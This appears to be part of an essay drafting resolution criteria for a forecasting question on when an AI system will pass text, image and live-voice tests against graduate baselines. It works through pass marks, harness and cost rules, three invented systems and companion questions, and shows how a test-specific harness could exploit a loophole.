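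**Voice test.** *The system handles 100 live phone calls of up to ten minutes each. In each call, it helps a stranger with a job that has five details to get right, such as rearranging a delivery. The caller interrupts twice and changes one detail. A call fails if any detail is wrong at the end, if more than two replies start over two seconds late, or if the system keeps talking for over a second after an interruption. Graduates take 100 matching calls under the same rules.* These limits define "long delays" and "excessive interruptions" exactly. If they are too strict for ordinary conversation, the graduates will fail calls too, which will lower the pass mark.

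**Pass mark.** *On each test, the system's score must be no more than 10 percentage points below the graduates' average.* With this margin, a system as good as the graduates will rarely fail by chance.

**Harness.** *The developer may supply any harness that is the same in all three tests and contains no answers.* This allows the memory settings that strongly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

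**Time and cost.** *The system has the same time limits as the graduates, including time spent reasoning. It may use up to $200 of computing an hour at public prices, counting every copy that runs.* The spending limit is five times the graduates' pay of $40 an hour. It prevents a developer from running thousands of copies and keeping the best answer, but doesn't require AI to be cheap.

**Tester.** *The Northgate Laboratory tests three systems of its choice every June and December, starting in June 2027. Each system gets one attempt per round, and the laboratory publishes every result.* Northgate is a fictional university group with no income from AI companies. Naming a tester makes someone responsible for running the tests, and publishing the failures stops anyone from reporting only a lucky run.

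**Resolver.** *Three people, named before the question opens and with no financial interest in the result, decide by majority whether the laboratory followed the rules. If it did, the question resolves to the date the laboratory published the pass.* Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who benefits from it, who certifies the result and who may change the definition. In this draft, the tester and the resolvers are separate, and neither can change the criteria.

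**Fallback.** *If the laboratory closes, the resolvers appoint another to follow the same published instructions. If nobody completes a round for 18 months, the platform annuls the question.* Tests can also end because systems pass them. Faisal reports that the ARC-AGI-2 contest format ended in December 2026 after four teams scored above 85%.

**Dates.** *The question opens on 1 February 2027 and closes on 31 December 2032 at 23:59 UTC. If no system has passed by then, it resolves to "later than 2032".* Khoja forecasts an 80% chance that a broader standard will be met before 2031, so six years should be long enough for the question to be informative. It is also short enough for a laboratory to arrange funding.

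The 10-point allowance makes a system that is as good as the graduates much less likely to fail by chance. Suppose the graduates average 80% on each test and the system has the same true ability. If it had to equal their average, it would have a 56% chance of passing each test and, if its results were independent, an 18% chance of passing all three. With the allowance, these chances rise to 99.4% and 98%. The allowance is generous to a system with a true ability of 70%, which would pass each test about 55% of the time, but a system at 60% would pass only 2.5% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a similar allowance for SPACE, where the pass mark is 80% and, according to Khoja and Hiscott, people averaged 88.9% on part of the test.

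The work is affordable. If grading a text answer takes ten minutes, a round with one system needs about this much paid time:

300 hours (text tasks) + 200 (grading) + 50 (images) + 50 (calls) = 600 hours

At $40 an hour, this costs $24,000. For comparison, ARC Prize lists about $26,000 for Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 with its Standard harness. Each extra system in the round adds only about 67 hours, because the laboratory can reuse the graduates' results. The estimate excludes computing and the cost of writing 300 new tasks every six months, which could well be the largest expense.

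### Three invented systems

Suppose graduates average 80% on every test, so the pass mark is 70%.

| System | Text | Image | Voice | Ruling under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, June 2028 | 84% | 79% | 41% | Not a pass |
| Birch with a special harness, December 2028 | 81% | 77% | 76% | Pass |
| Cedar, according to its developer | 92% | 90% | 88% | Not a pass |

**Alder** fails because its replies on the phone often start too late. The ruling is clear and fits the purpose, since the question is partly about live speech. But the public record shows only that the question is still open, so readers can't distinguish this result from a failure on all three tests.

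**Birch** runs in a harness that its developer built after reading the test descriptions. The harness detects which test is running and gives the model instructions that engineers wrote for that kind of task, such as a procedure for counting hidden objects. The system is one program and contains no answers, so it satisfies the draft. The resolvers have to count it as a pass, even though much of its apparent generality came from the engineers.

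**Cedar** is a model that only its developer can use. The developer reports that it beat the graduates on tasks from earlier rounds. This report might have counted as a "confident credible statement" under the 2020 weak AGI question. Under the draft, the question stays open even if all three resolvers believe the report, because outsiders can't check the harness, the computing cost or the number of attempts. If the developer releases Cedar in March 2029, the laboratory can test it that June. The recorded date will then be later than the date when Cedar could first pass, but anyone will be able to inspect the evidence for it.

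### Rewriting the harness clause

The harness clause worked worst because it led to a clear ruling that contradicted the question's purpose. Requiring one harness for all the tests stops a developer from swapping programs between them, but a single program can contain three sets of instructions. A better clause would be:

*The system runs in a harness that its developer has offered to ordinary customers for at least 90 days. The harness may store notes, keep the model's earlier reasoning and summarise old material. It may not contain instructions written for these tests. The laboratory uses the same settings throughout and adds only the connections needed to display a task or carry a call.*

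Birch's special harness would break this rule, but the memory settings that OpenAI described in July 2026 would not.

However, Birch's developer could sell the special harness for 90 days and deny having written it for the tests. The laboratory should also replace at least half of the task types in every round and keep the new types secret until testing ends. A harness tuned to the old types would then help with only part of each test. The 90-day wait could also delay a real improvement in a harness by one round.

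The author can make these changes freely before the question opens, but afterwards they belong in a new question.

### One companion question for each test

Three companion questions can cover when *any* AI system will first pass each of the text, image and voice tests. They use the same laboratory, rounds and pass marks as the main question, so they require no extra testing.

Suppose the laboratory tests Birch under the revised clause, with the harness that ordinary customers use. It scores 62% on text, 60% on images and 75% on voice. The four questions then develop as follows:

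| After this result | Text question | Image question | Voice question | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, June 2028 | Resolved | Resolved | Open | Open |
| Birch, December 2028 | Resolved | Resolved | Resolved | Open |
| Cedar, developer's report only | No change | No change | No change | Open |

Suppose that by the end of 2028, different systems have between them passed all three tests, but no single system has passed them all. Someone who saw only the main question would not know that every test had been passed.

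The companion questions also make the main forecast easier to interpret. Suppose that in 2027 forecasters give a 90% chance that some system will pass the text test by the end of 2028, 80% for images, 50% for voice, and 35% for the main question. The companion forecasts show that live speech is the main obstacle. A reader couldn't tell this from the 35% alone, which could also mean that all three tests are moderately hard. The main forecast is lower than the 50% for voice because a system that passes the voice test might fail another.

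Hendrycks and colleagues similarly advise reporting a system's scores for all ten abilities, not just the total. But the companion questions are closely related. Bosse and colleagues want the questions in a set to be as independent as possible, because otherwise a forecaster who is right about AI progress in general would get credit for the same insight several times. A platform that ranks forecasters could reduce this repeated credit by giving the four questions the combined weight of one.

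Another companion question could cover long-term memory, which the main question doesn't test. Hendrycks and colleagues propose showing a system several invented people, then asking about them in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with internet search switched off. A question based on this test could run alongside the others without making the main question harder to pass.
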